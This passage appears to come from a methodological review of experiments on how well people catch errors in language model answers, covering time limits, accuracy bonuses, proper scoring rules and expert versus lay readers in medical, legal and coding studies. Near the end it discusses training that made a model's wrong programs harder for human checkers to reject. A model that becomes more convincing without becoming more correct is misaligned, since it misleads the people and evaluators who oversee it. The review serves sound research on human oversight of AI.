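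Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered a similar problem without a time limit in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*. They showed 24 people 15 language model answers, each 42 to 150 words long, to questions from a critical thinking test. In seven of the answers, the researchers had replaced the conclusion with a wrong one and left the reasoning intact, so careful readers could notice the contradiction.

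Friedman and colleagues estimate that people caught 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. A medium length may give readers enough reasoning to check without tiring them. But the study had only seven wrong answers divided among three lengths, so the result may depend on which questions happened to get medium-length answers. Longer answers also took longer to read, and the researchers did not record reading times. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of length and time, and suggest limiting or recording time in future.

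If the experimenter assigns time limits at random, any difference between the groups comes from the limits. But a strict limit makes recorded times a poor measure of how long people wanted to spend. Wen and colleagues' programmers used an average of at least nine of their ten minutes on each model's programs, so they could hardly have spent much longer on the harder ones.

Without a time limit, an experiment can record how long people choose to spend on a question, but not how that time affects their accuracy. Extra time can look helpful because careful people take longer, or harmful because hard questions take longer. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found signs of both patterns in an experiment where 52 people used AI advice to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of block-like creatures. When the stakes were low, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct diagnosis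 that the AI disputed. When the stakes were higher, that pattern disappeared and may have reversed.

People with a lot at stake may have spent the most time on the pictures they found most confusing, and deferred to the AI for the same reason, so this result doesn't show that thinking for longer makes them more gullible. An experimenter could test whether it does by randomly assigning people to a tight time limit, a generous one or none, showing all of them the same texts, and recording how long they take in each case.

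### Payment that comes with feedback

Experimenters can also test the effort view by changing what they pay people for. A flat fee is the same whatever people answer. A per-item bonus adds money for each right answer, and a threshold bonus goes only to people who reach a target score.

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid 238 of 450 online participants 20 cents for each right answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery. These participants also learned after each question whether they were right. The others got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

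| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People who consulted the chatbot rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers with the bonus and feedback, compared with 20.0% without them. They also adopted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

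The effort view predicts this, but the experiment cannot show that money caused it, because the same people received both a bonus for right answers and feedback. The feedback showed them that the chatbot was often wrong, which gave them a reason to check even if they didn't care about the money. Shaw and Nave could have separated the two effects by adding one group with only the bonus and another with only the feedback.

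With the bonus and feedback, people answered more questions correctly when the chatbot was wrong. But they improved even more on the question without a chatbot, so a wrong chatbot lowered their accuracy by 18.7 points compared with working alone, against 11.7 points for the other group. This 7-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that the bonus and feedback reduced the loss from a wrong chatbot.

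### A loss for wrong answers

A bonus for right answers with no penalty for wrong ones gives people no reason to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia and colleagues gave people that reason in three of their five experiments on film details, with the 10-cent gains and losses described earlier. Someone who has a probability *q* of being right can expect to earn

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) cents

by answering. This is positive only when *q* is above 50%, so a person who wants to earn as much as possible on average should decline whenever their confidence is lower. More generally, the lowest confidence at which answering pays is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. With no penalty it is zero, and people should always guess.

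The first two experiments had no stakes. Access to AI reduced the share of questions that people declined to answer from 36% to 6% in the first experiment (314 people) and from 44% to 3% in the second (310 people). The researchers ran the second because the chatbot in the first had failed to reply to about 10% of requests, and they used recorded replies from then on.

The other three experiments added the stakes for some participants. One, described earlier, reminded people of the payments at every question. The table gives the results of the other two. In one, 812 people could request AI advice and rated their confidence after each question. In the other, 853 people saw the advice automatically.

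| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice on request** | | | | |
| Declined to answer | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Average confidence (0–100) | 29.6 | 37.7 | 75.9 | 73.5 |
| **Advice shown automatically** | | | | |
| Declined to answer | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Answered correctly | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

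People without AI answered some questions that, by their own confidence estimates, they should have declined. With stakes, their average confidence was 37.7%, but they declined only 21% of the questions. If they had been at least 50% confident on every question they answered, their average would have been at least 39.5%, even with zero confidence on the rest.

Across the three experiments with stakes, that mistake cost people without AI about a cent or less per question, because they were right on 42% to 45% of the questions they answered, just under the break-even point. People with AI were right on only 15% to 18% of their answers and lost about 6 cents per question.

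People with AI were also far more overconfident. When money was at stake, their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 56 points, compared with about 4 for people without AI. An experimenter could test whether people act on their confidence ratings by raising the penalty to 30 cents. The break-even point would then be 75%, so people who are about 73% confident should decline.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people decline questions more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments showed the weakening. In the two experiments with reminders, stakes increased the share of declined questions by about 6 percentage points among people with AI and by 5 to 9 points among people without it. People with AI still declined far less often than people without it.

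Stakes also changed what people did with the advice. By the researchers' answer key, at most two of the 18 recorded replies contained an acceptable answer, such as that the cartoon turtle was green. Someone who copied every reply would have scored between 6% and 11%. Without stakes, people with AI did hardly better, scoring between 7% and 11%. With stakes, they scored between 14% and 17%, partly because they asked for advice less often. But stakes also doubled accuracy when the advice appeared automatically, so some people must have rejected advice they saw.

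Larger sums might have made people even more careful. People may also have doubted that the penalty was real, since six wrong answers would have cost 60 cents and the basic fee was only £0.30. Anyone who assumed the researchers would not collect the money had no reason to decline.

### Bonuses for reaching a target

Jain and colleagues used a threshold bonus in their fact-checking experiments. Raters who judged at least six sentences and got at least 80% right earned an extra hour's pay. Unaided raters scored 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.30). The bonus also did not help raters who saw search results and quotations (72.4% with it, 73.3% without). Raters who saw the AI's full reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on the AI.

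This is weaker evidence against the effort view than it looks. The margin of error for unaided raters runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 8. The bonus also seemed to help them with the sentences that the AI got wrong, where accuracy rose from about 61% to 67%. That result only just reached significance (p = 0.049), and it was one of several comparisons. The assisted groups with a bonus worked a week later than those without one, so other differences between the two weeks could have affected their results.

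A threshold also gives some people much more reason to try than others. Suppose a rater judges 36 sentences, about the average in the main experiments, and is right 70% of the time. That rater has an 11% chance of reaching 80%, which rises to 29% if their accuracy improves to 75%. But someone who improves from 50% to 55% has less than a 1% chance at either level, and someone who is right 90% of the time already has a 98% chance. A per-item bonus would pay all three more for the same improvement.

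Johnson also used threshold bonuses, and found that people with more at stake followed more of the AI's wrong advice. The low-stakes group could earn a £1.50 bonus, which shrank if their accuracy fell below 75% and disappeared at 60%. The high-stakes group could earn £4.50, which shrank below 90% and disappeared at 75%. The high-stakes group also read that the disease was life-threatening. They took longer over each diagnosis but were no more accurate.

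The AI was right on 70% of the pictures. Someone who copied it every time would have earned about £1 in the low-stakes group and nothing in the high-stakes group, so relying on it more was a poor way to earn the larger bonus. But participants couldn't easily have known this, especially because the AI's first six recommendations were always right.

The size of the bonus, the target and the description of the disease all changed together, so the result does not show that money makes people more gullible. The two groups also rated the importance of the diagnosis equally highly, so the high-stakes group may not have felt that more was at stake. Johnson suggests that people under pressure may have doubted their own judgement and deferred to the AI. This would be a problem for the effort view, since these people apparently tried harder and still accepted more errors.

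### Paying people to work alone

An experimenter who pays people to distrust an AI may make them reject its correct answers too. If 80% of the AI's answers are correct, catching an extra 20% of the wrong ones raises accuracy by 4 percentage points, but rejecting an extra 5% of the correct ones lowers it by the same amount.

Holstein and colleagues tested this kind of payment with 180 people who identified objects in distorted images. Everyone had five minutes for up to 30 images, so time spent on one image left less for the others. The first group earned 6 pence for each right answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had solved the image themselves and the AI was not confident about it.

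The extra pay reduced how often people accepted the AI's suggestion, from 50.5% of images in the first group to 13.0% in the second and 19.9% in the third. On images where the AI was usually better than people, acceptance fell from 73.4% in the first group to 29.7% in the second and 52.3% in the third. Holstein and colleagues call this under-reliance, meaning that people rejected advice they should have taken.

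Yet accuracy on those same images did not fall, at 81.4% in the first group, 84.1% in the second and 87.1% in the third. Many people who chose to solve an image themselves then gave the AI's answer. Some had probably reached the same answer on their own, but others wrote that they agreed with the AI and chose to solve the image for the bonus. Counting only how often people accept an AI's suggestion can therefore greatly exaggerate how much good advice they reject, so their final answers are a better measure.

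Overall accuracy was 64.3%, 63.2% and 65.3% in the three groups. Holstein and colleagues report that both bonuses had a significant effect, but the differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary test could not distinguish differences that small from chance. The experiment clearly shows that payment can change which button people press, but it is less clear that payment made their answers more accurate.

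### Looking up the answer

Paying participants for accuracy rewards correct answers however they get them. Participants working from home can search the web or ask another chatbot, and a bonus gives them more reason to do so. This outside help can greatly improve accuracy even if they read the text no more carefully, so an experimenter may wrongly attribute the improvement to more careful reading.

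Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside aids. The unpaid group in their third experiment got 42.4% right on the question without a chatbot, slightly less than the 45.8% that people working alone scored in the laboratory, so there is little sign that they looked up the answers. With the bonus and feedback, accuracy on that question rose to 64.2%. Greater effort could explain the increase, but so could outside aids, because the puzzles are well known and an ordinary chatbot can solve many of them. Repeating the experiment in a laboratory, without phones, would show how much of the increase remained.

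The film questions allow a rough estimate of how many people sought outside help because of the money. Marcoccia and colleagues put the six questions to ChatGPT, which gave an acceptable answer to five. People without AI answered about 27% of the questions correctly. If the money had led one in ten of them to ask ChatGPT all six questions, their overall accuracy would have risen by 5 to 6 percentage points.

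It rose by 6 points in the experiment that asked about confidence, but not at all in the two later experiments, which reminded people of the stakes at every question and so gave them more reason to cheat. Therefore, few people probably turned to another chatbot because of the 10-cent payments. More might do so for larger payments, and the estimate does not count people who would have looked up the answers without being paid.

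An experimenter could check for outside help more directly by including a question that popular chatbots get wrong in a recognizable way. ChatGPT told Marcoccia and colleagues that a character in an Italian comedy drives a scooter, when she drives a Toyota. If many participants assigned to work without AI had also answered "a scooter", the answer would probably have come from a chatbot. The method stops working once chatbots answer the question correctly, so the experimenter has to test it again just before the study.

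Software can detect some use of outside help. Zhi and colleagues forbade other tools and warned participants that an alert would appear if they left the page. But such an alert can't detect someone using a phone, and the warning may make people more careful than they would be at home. If the aim is to learn how people read in ordinary life, when they can look things up, it makes more sense to allow outside help and record it, as Yazan and colleagues did with a browser extension.

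## Expert and non-expert readers

Giving people more time or money doesn't help them notice a mistake they know too little to recognize. Some experimenters therefore recruit doctors, lawyers or programmers, either to supply the answer key or to be the readers whose accuracy they test.

An experimenter who uses the same kind of expert to write the answer key and to judge the answers may miss a gap between approval and correctness, because both groups can make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gives 100 medical answers, of which 30 are wrong, and 10 of the wrong ones repeat an outdated belief that most doctors still hold. The doctors who write the key mark those 10 as right. Other doctors then accept all 70 right answers, the 10 outdated ones and 4 of the other 20 wrong ones. By the doctors' key, the false positive rate is 20% (4 of 20) and approval exceeds output correctness by 4 points (84%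 against 80%). The true false positive rate is 47% (14 of 30), and the true gap is 14 points. To avoid this error, the experimenter has to base the key on evidence that the readers don't have, such as what later happened to the patients.

Experts also disagree with one another. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three doctors judged ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions that hospital staff had sent to a drug information centre. A doctor with one year's experience found factual errors in 45.7% of the answers, one with four years' in 32.9%, and a specialist with 23 years' in 55.7%. If the specialist's verdicts are used as the answer key, the doctor with four years' experience missed at least 16 of 39 faulty answers, a false positive rate of at least 41%. If that doctor's verdicts are used instead, the specialist wrongly flagged at least 16 answers.

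Expert approval does not show that a text is accurate. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists and general users both rated model-written answers above answers written by licensed therapists. An experimenter who used the therapists' ratings as the measure of accuracy would conclude that the general users' approval was justified, but both groups might have liked the same style.

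### The same answers for doctors and the public

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used doctors to set the answer key and members of the public as readers. They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors judged the accuracy of each GPT-3 answer, and the researchers classed 56% as high-accuracy and the rest as low-accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people each read ten question-and-answer pairs without knowing who had written the answers.

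| | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy | Doctors' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People barely distinguished the accurate GPT-3 answers from the inaccurate ones. Their yes-or-no judgments of validity had an AUC of about 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three columns.

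The 87% may overstate the false positive rate, because some of those answers may not have been wrong. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if three doctors said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". The doctors' verdicts also seem to have depended on knowing who wrote the answers. Three of the four later judged the HealthTap replies, knowing the source of each text, and rated GPT-3's answers well below the doctors' replies. Six other doctors, who did not know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy.

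The key may therefore partly reflect prejudice against AI, in which case the public was less mistaken than it appears. Or the doctors who knew that a program had written the answers may have looked harder for errors and found real ones. Asking them to name the error in each answer would have helped show which explanation is right. Hedrih (2025) also points out in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* that doctors who volunteer on a forum may not be giving their best answers, which makes them a low standard for comparison.

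Later studies with newer models found a similar contrast. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) showed five doctors and ten lay readers the same 90 answers, written by ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 in response to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The doctors' ratings differed clearly between the models, with ChatGPT highest for accuracy and lowest for potential harm. Lay readers rated all three about equally well, and they tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the doctors rated them as more accurate and complete.

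But the doctors rated qualities such as accuracy and completeness, while the lay readers rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the answer. Some of the contrast between the groups may come from these different questions rather than from medical knowledge.

*Evaluating large language models in pediatric fever management* reports a similar result from questionnaires for doctors and for relatives of sick children. Doctors scored the models higher for accuracy than for other qualities, but the relatives' scores did not differ significantly between qualities. People who cannot judge accuracy may score every quality on the same general impression. Lay readers in both studies did not give verdicts that the researchers could score against an answer key, so the results show that lay approval misses differences that doctors notice, but they do not show how often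 lay readers are wrong.

### Knowledge, checking and familiarity

A doctor may judge a medical answer better than a layperson because the doctor knows enough medicine to recognize an error without looking anything up. The doctor may also be better at finding and weighing evidence, a skill that helps even on unfamiliar subjects, or may know the mistakes a model tends to make, such as inventing references. A historian who has caught many invented references might check a medical answer better than a doctor who has never used a chatbot.

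Doctors and the public differ in subject knowledge, skill at checking, and familiarity with the model's answers, so comparing the two groups doesn't separate the effects of these factors. An experimenter can measure subject knowledge by asking readers the question before they see the text. To measure skill at checking, the experimenter can give readers a subject that none of them knows and let them search. To test the effect of familiarity, the experimenter could have a random half of the readers first study some of the model's past answers with the errors marked.

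Frequent use is a poor substitute for that training. In a survey of the British public, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that using language models was the strongest predictor of trusting the information they provide. Regular users may have learned that the models are usually right, or they may rarely find out when an answer was wrong. The survey cannot show which explanation is right, but it gives no reason to think experienced users are better at spotting mistakes.

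### Questioning a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) chose topics that few people know. In their first study, 192 people from Prolific each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The researchers gave each person three questions that the model had already answered correctly and one that it had answered wrongly. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

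For each question, participants first guessed alone and stated a probability. They then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, without consulting anything else, and revised their answer. The instructions suggested ways to catch mistakes, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75% (p = 0.007). On average, they would have done better by asking the model once and copying its answer.

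Participants made mistakes both by accepting the model's wrong answers and by rejecting some of its right ones. Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model had originally answered wrongly, and 72 of them got it right. Given their overall accuracy, they must have answered about 82% of the other questions correctly. Compared with copying the model's answers, catching some of its mistakes raised their accuracy by about 9 points, but rejecting some of its right answers lowered it by about 13.

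Only some of the 72 successes came from good questioning. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had chosen the wrong one when the researchers first asked. The rest included slips, lucky guesses and one person who broke the rules by looking elsewhere.

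Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement over their first guesses was not significantly larger. They did better on the questions that the model had originally got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

Recchia and colleagues also told half of the participants that they could earn a £6 bonus, which made no detectable difference to their accuracy or to how much they trusted the model's answer. This is weak evidence about whether people accept wrong answers to save effort, because the bonus did not depend on the participants' own accuracy. They would earn it only if imitating their way of questioning made GPT-3.5 at least 10 percentage points more accurate on new questions. Nobody earned it, although one person's method raised the model's accuracy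 from 75% to 84.9%.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

For their second study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers who had done well enough in a shorter version of the task. Each answered 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was correct 75% of the time, then searched the web for about 20 minutes per question, or about 16 hours in all. They could not use chatbots. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help check its answer.

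After this research, participants were about as accurate as GPT-4. Those given the list of GPT-4's suggestions scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help, so the list may have wasted some participants' time.

The research also raised people's confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers, though not as much as in its right ones. This happened even among the 39 people in a later group who earned $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues blame confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what people already believe. If GPT-4 gave three reasons for a wrong answer, for example, a person might confirm one of them and accept the whole answer.

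That is plausible, but the evidence people found may itself have been misleading. A web page written for the public could easily support the wrong option on a hard legal question. Giving some people an argument for the right option on the same questions would show whether GPT-4's answer changed how they interpreted the evidence.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the answers, while two others scored 50.0% and 58.3%. The standard deviation was 12 points, compared with 6 and 4 points in the two main groups. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points on a 48-question test.

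Some of the ten were therefore probably much better researchers than others, while the 106 showed no sign of such differences. Seeing the answers may have pulled good and bad researchers alike towards GPT-4's own score. Because there were only ten people in the smaller group, and they were recruited separately, this explanation is only a promising idea to test. If it is right, experimenters who want to measure readers' skill at checking should do so before showing them the model's answer.

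Professional experience in medicine or law did not significantly predict how much probability people gave to the right answers, and neither did having learned a constructed language. But few participants had such experience, and the analysis tested for an advantage across all the questions together, so a doctor who did better only on the surgery questions would hardly have affected the result.

### Readers who know what the model does not

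In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could talk to a model answered more questions correctly than people alone or the model alone, on both QuALITY and MMLU, a test of factual knowledge in many subjects. They seemed good at finding the model's mistakes by questioning it.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest a simpler explanation for MMLU, which is that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model. If the model is right on a share *m* of the questions, and people already know the answer to a share *k* of those it gets wrong, their accuracy will be

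*m* + (1 − *m*) × *k*

With *m* at 70% and *k* at 30%, people score 79%, 9 points more than the model. But their false positive rate is still 70%, because they accept every mistake they did not already know about. Their advantage shrinks as the model improves, and it disappears if the model learns everything its readers know.

The evidence for this explanation is the length of the conversations. On MMLU, people who ended with the right answer sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with the wrong one. When Bowman and colleagues repeated the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If questioning the model had exposed its mistakes, longer conversations should have led to more right answers. However, people probably talk for longer about harder questions, which they are more likely to get wrong. On QuALITY, conversation length had no detectable relationship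 with accuracy, so the explanation may not apply to reading a story.

The first study by Recchia and colleagues fits their explanation, since its participants knew little about the subjects and did not beat the model. That study also used different questions and a different model, so lack of knowledge may not be the only reason.

### Doctors as the readers under test

Subject knowledge does not prevent over-reliance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor's own answer was right and the model's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 92% of the time if none of the model's cited sources seemed to support the wrong answer, but only 35% of the time if at least one did.

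Doctors were also more likely to correct their own mistakes when a source supported the model's answer. When they were wrong and the model was right, they switched to the model's answer 77% of the time with a supporting source and 34% without one. But the participants themselves judged whether a source supported an answer, and people who already find an answer convincing may be more likely to see support for it, so the sources may explain only part of the difference.

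In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The groups differed by less than three points when the suggestions were right, so a test with only good advice would have missed most of the benefit of experience. This study used images rather than written explanations, but *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar result from a simulation with written cases. More training made radiology residents less likely to follow an AI too readily, though only 20 residents took part.

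Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that does well by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone performed strongly. Lack of medical knowledge may therefore only partly explain why members of the public sometimes do worse with a chatbot than the chatbot does alone.

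### Members of the public as patients

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested 1,298 people in the UK using ten scenarios that doctors helped to write, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. Participants imagined having the symptoms at home, then tried to identify the condition and choose what to do, such as calling a doctor or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version of GPT, Llama or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source. The control group mainly used Google, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*.

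| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. A developer who had tested only the chatbots, without users, would have expected them to help a lot, at least with identifying conditions.

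The chatbots were answering different questions in the two rows, so the drop from 94.9% to under 34.5% does not measure how badly people read. CNA reports that about half of the mistakes seemed to come from what users typed. One person mentioned severe stomach pains but left out their location and frequency, and the chatbot suggested indigestion instead of gallstones. People who lack medical knowledge may not know which symptoms matter, which can make the chatbot's answer worse before anyone reads it. Bean and colleagues also found that the chatbots often mixed good and poor recommendations, which people struggled to tell apart.

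The researchers could have separated these problems by showing another group the chatbots' answers to the full scenarios. If those readers had identified the right condition nearly every time, most of the loss would have come from poorly described symptoms. If they had done badly, the problem would have been how they read or used the answers.

Training may help with both. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomized trial of 68 students. Those with a language model identified the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. The students saw different cases from Bean and colleagues' participants, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of medical knowledge. The trial does show that people who know something about a subject can gain a lot from a model, even when they usually miss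 the answer on their own.

Newer chatbots may also do better with the public. OpenAI told reporters that it had retired the model in Bean and colleagues' study, and that current versions of ChatGPT are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. That could help people who leave out important symptoms. But *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which examined real conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that the share of high-risk health responses rose with successive models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. People may have brought more serious problems to the later models, so the trend does not show that the same question would now get a worse answer. Still, it means OpenAI's figures are not enough to dismiss Bean and colleagues' result.

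### When only lay readers show a gap

If lay readers accept many wrong medical answers and doctors accept few, the lay readers may know too little medicine, even if the text is not misleading. That could reasonably explain a high false positive rate on a single set of texts. But missing knowledge, like haste or tiredness, cannot explain why similar readers accept more wrong answers from one model than from another.

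An experimenter can test how much a reader's knowledge matters by showing experts and non-experts texts a model wrote before and after a stage of training. If the false positive rate rises from 60% to 80% among the public but only from 20% to 22% among doctors, the training has made errors harder to notice mainly for people who cannot recognize them from memory. The change in the text still caused the increase among the public. If the rate rises by 20 points in both groups, medical knowledge did not reduce the effect of the training.

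Whether the expert or non-expert result matters more depends on who will use the model. Most users of a public chatbot are lay readers, so testing it only on doctors would badly underestimate the harm. A gap among the public would matter much less for a tool that only hospital specialists use.

The questions should also resemble those that users ask. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong. Probably for that reason, people were more confident about the model's bare answers, and spent less time on them, when the answers were wrong. The researchers warn that this result may not generalize.

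Experiments with lay readers also need a control group that does what those readers would do without the model. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, a model that was right 75% of the time raised people's accuracy by 16 points over unaided guessing. In their second, people who had GPT-4's answers and could search the web did about as well as the ten who only searched. Comparing a chatbot only with unaided guessing would therefore make it look far more useful than it is to someone with a search engine.

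## Scoring rules for reported confidence

A reader who is 95% confident in a wrong answer has been misled more than one who is 55% confident in it. An experiment can measure this difference by asking readers for the probability that the answer is correct.

A reader who reports 80% confidence may not be 80% confident. They may pick a round number to finish quickly, or a higher one to seem knowledgeable. If the number has no consequences for them, they have little reason to work out what they really think. Suppose readers are right 70% of the time and believe as much, but write 80% because it sounds about right. The experimenter will then measure ten points of overconfidence, even though the readers' beliefs match their accuracy.

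Some people also find the scale confusing. Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, tested 470 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. On six simple probability questions, such as the chance that a die comes up even, people averaged about three right answers, and 18% got none right. Burdea and Woon then explained a belief scale from 0 to 100 and asked five questions about it. A third of people got at least one question wrong twice. Payment can't clear up this confusion, but it can give people who understand the scale a reason to be honest.

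### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty or a payment based on a reported probability and the actual outcome. The rule is proper if readers get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

Many rules that look reasonable are not proper. Suppose an experimenter pays one cent for each percentage point that a reader assigns to the true outcome. A reader who believes an answer has a 60% chance of being right can expect 52 cents for reporting 60% (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40) but 60 cents for reporting 100%, so this reader maximizes expected pay by claiming to be certain.

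The quadratic rule, also called the Brier score, avoids this problem by squaring the error. If *r* is the reported probability that an answer is right, the penalty is (1 − *r*)² when it is right and *r*² when it is wrong. A reader whose true belief is *q* therefore expects a penalty of

*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*²

which rearranges to

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)²

The reader can't change the first part. The second part is smallest, at zero, when *r* equals *q*, so honesty is the best policy.

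The logarithmic rule is also proper. Its penalty is −ln *r* when the answer is right and −ln(1 − *r*) when it is wrong. The slope of the expected penalty is −*q*/*r* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*), which is zero only when *r* equals *q*. The table shows the expected penalties for a reader who is 60% sure the answer is right.

| Reported probability | Quadratic penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
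| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 99% | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| 100% | 0.40 | infinite |

The quadratic and logarithmic rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. When a reader raises their confidence in a wrong answer from 95% to 99%, the quadratic penalty rises from 0.90 to 0.98, while the logarithmic penalty rises from 3.0 to 4.6. The logarithmic rule therefore suits an experimenter who cares most about confident mistakes, but one careless report of 99% can dominate a reader's score. The logarithmic penalty is also infinite when a reader gives a wrong answer 100% confidence, so an experimenter who pays readers by this rule has to limit reports to a range such as 1% to 99%.

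Experimenters can also use these formulas to grade readers without paying them. In the example at the start, readers wrote 90% beside answers they accepted and 10% beside those they rejected. Their average quadratic penalty was 0.28 for the original answers and 0.31 for the persuasive rewrite. Someone who knew only that the model was right 60% of the time, and wrote 60% beside every answer, would have had a lower penalty than either group, at 0.24.

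### What Wen and colleagues paid for

Wen and colleagues paid their programmers according to whether each verdict was right and how confident the programmer was in it. In the table, *q* is the chance that the programmer's favoured verdict is right, so it is at least 0.5.

| Stated confidence in the verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong | Expected pay | When *q* = 0.5 | When *q* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
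| 100% | $9 | $1 | 1 + 8*q* | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 | 2 + 2*q* | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| 50% ("not sure") | $2 | $2 | 2 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Claiming certainty pays more on average than claiming 75% whenever *q* is above one-sixth, which it always is. A risk-neutral reader, who cares only about average pay, should therefore claim to be certain even when guessing. Even a very cautious reader has no financial reason to choose "not sure", because claiming 75% never pays less and sometimes pays $2 more.

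Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage answers of 50%. They say that their payments are not a proper scoring rule and that nobody should treat the confidence figures as true probabilities.

A proper scoring rule would have been awkward here. If it paid $9 for being certain and right and $2 for "not sure", it would have to charge the reader at least $5 for being certain and wrong. With a smaller charge, a guess labelled as certain would earn more than $2 on average.

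A quadratic rule could give readers more reason to report their confidence honestly but less reason to check the program. It could keep the payments for answers marked as certain at $9 if right and $1 if wrong, but it would then pay $8.50 or $4.50 at 75% confidence and $7 for "not sure". Readers would earn the most on average by choosing the option nearest to their true belief, but they could also earn $7 without looking at the program. Someone who worked until they were 90% sure would average $8.20, only $1.20 more for up to ten minutes of checking. Under the payments that Wen and colleagues used, the same work adds $3.20 to the average earnings from a guess labelled as certain.

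In the reading task, readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one, whatever confidence they reported. This gave them a financial reason to choose the right side but not to report their confidence carefully.

The verdicts are more trustworthy than the confidence figures because, at any given level of confidence above 50%, a reader in either task earns more by choosing the side they think more likely. The main weakness is that Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a refusal but discouraged programmers from choosing it, which probably turned some refusals into acceptances.

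Guessing may explain part of the increase in false positives after training, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. The trained model's programs were harder to follow, so they may have left more readers unsure, and an unsure reader who has to pick a side might accept about half the time. The false positive rate after training was 47.9%, close to what guessing would produce. But if readers had simply started guessing, they would probably also have rejected more of the correct programs, and the approval and error figures suggest that they hardly did.

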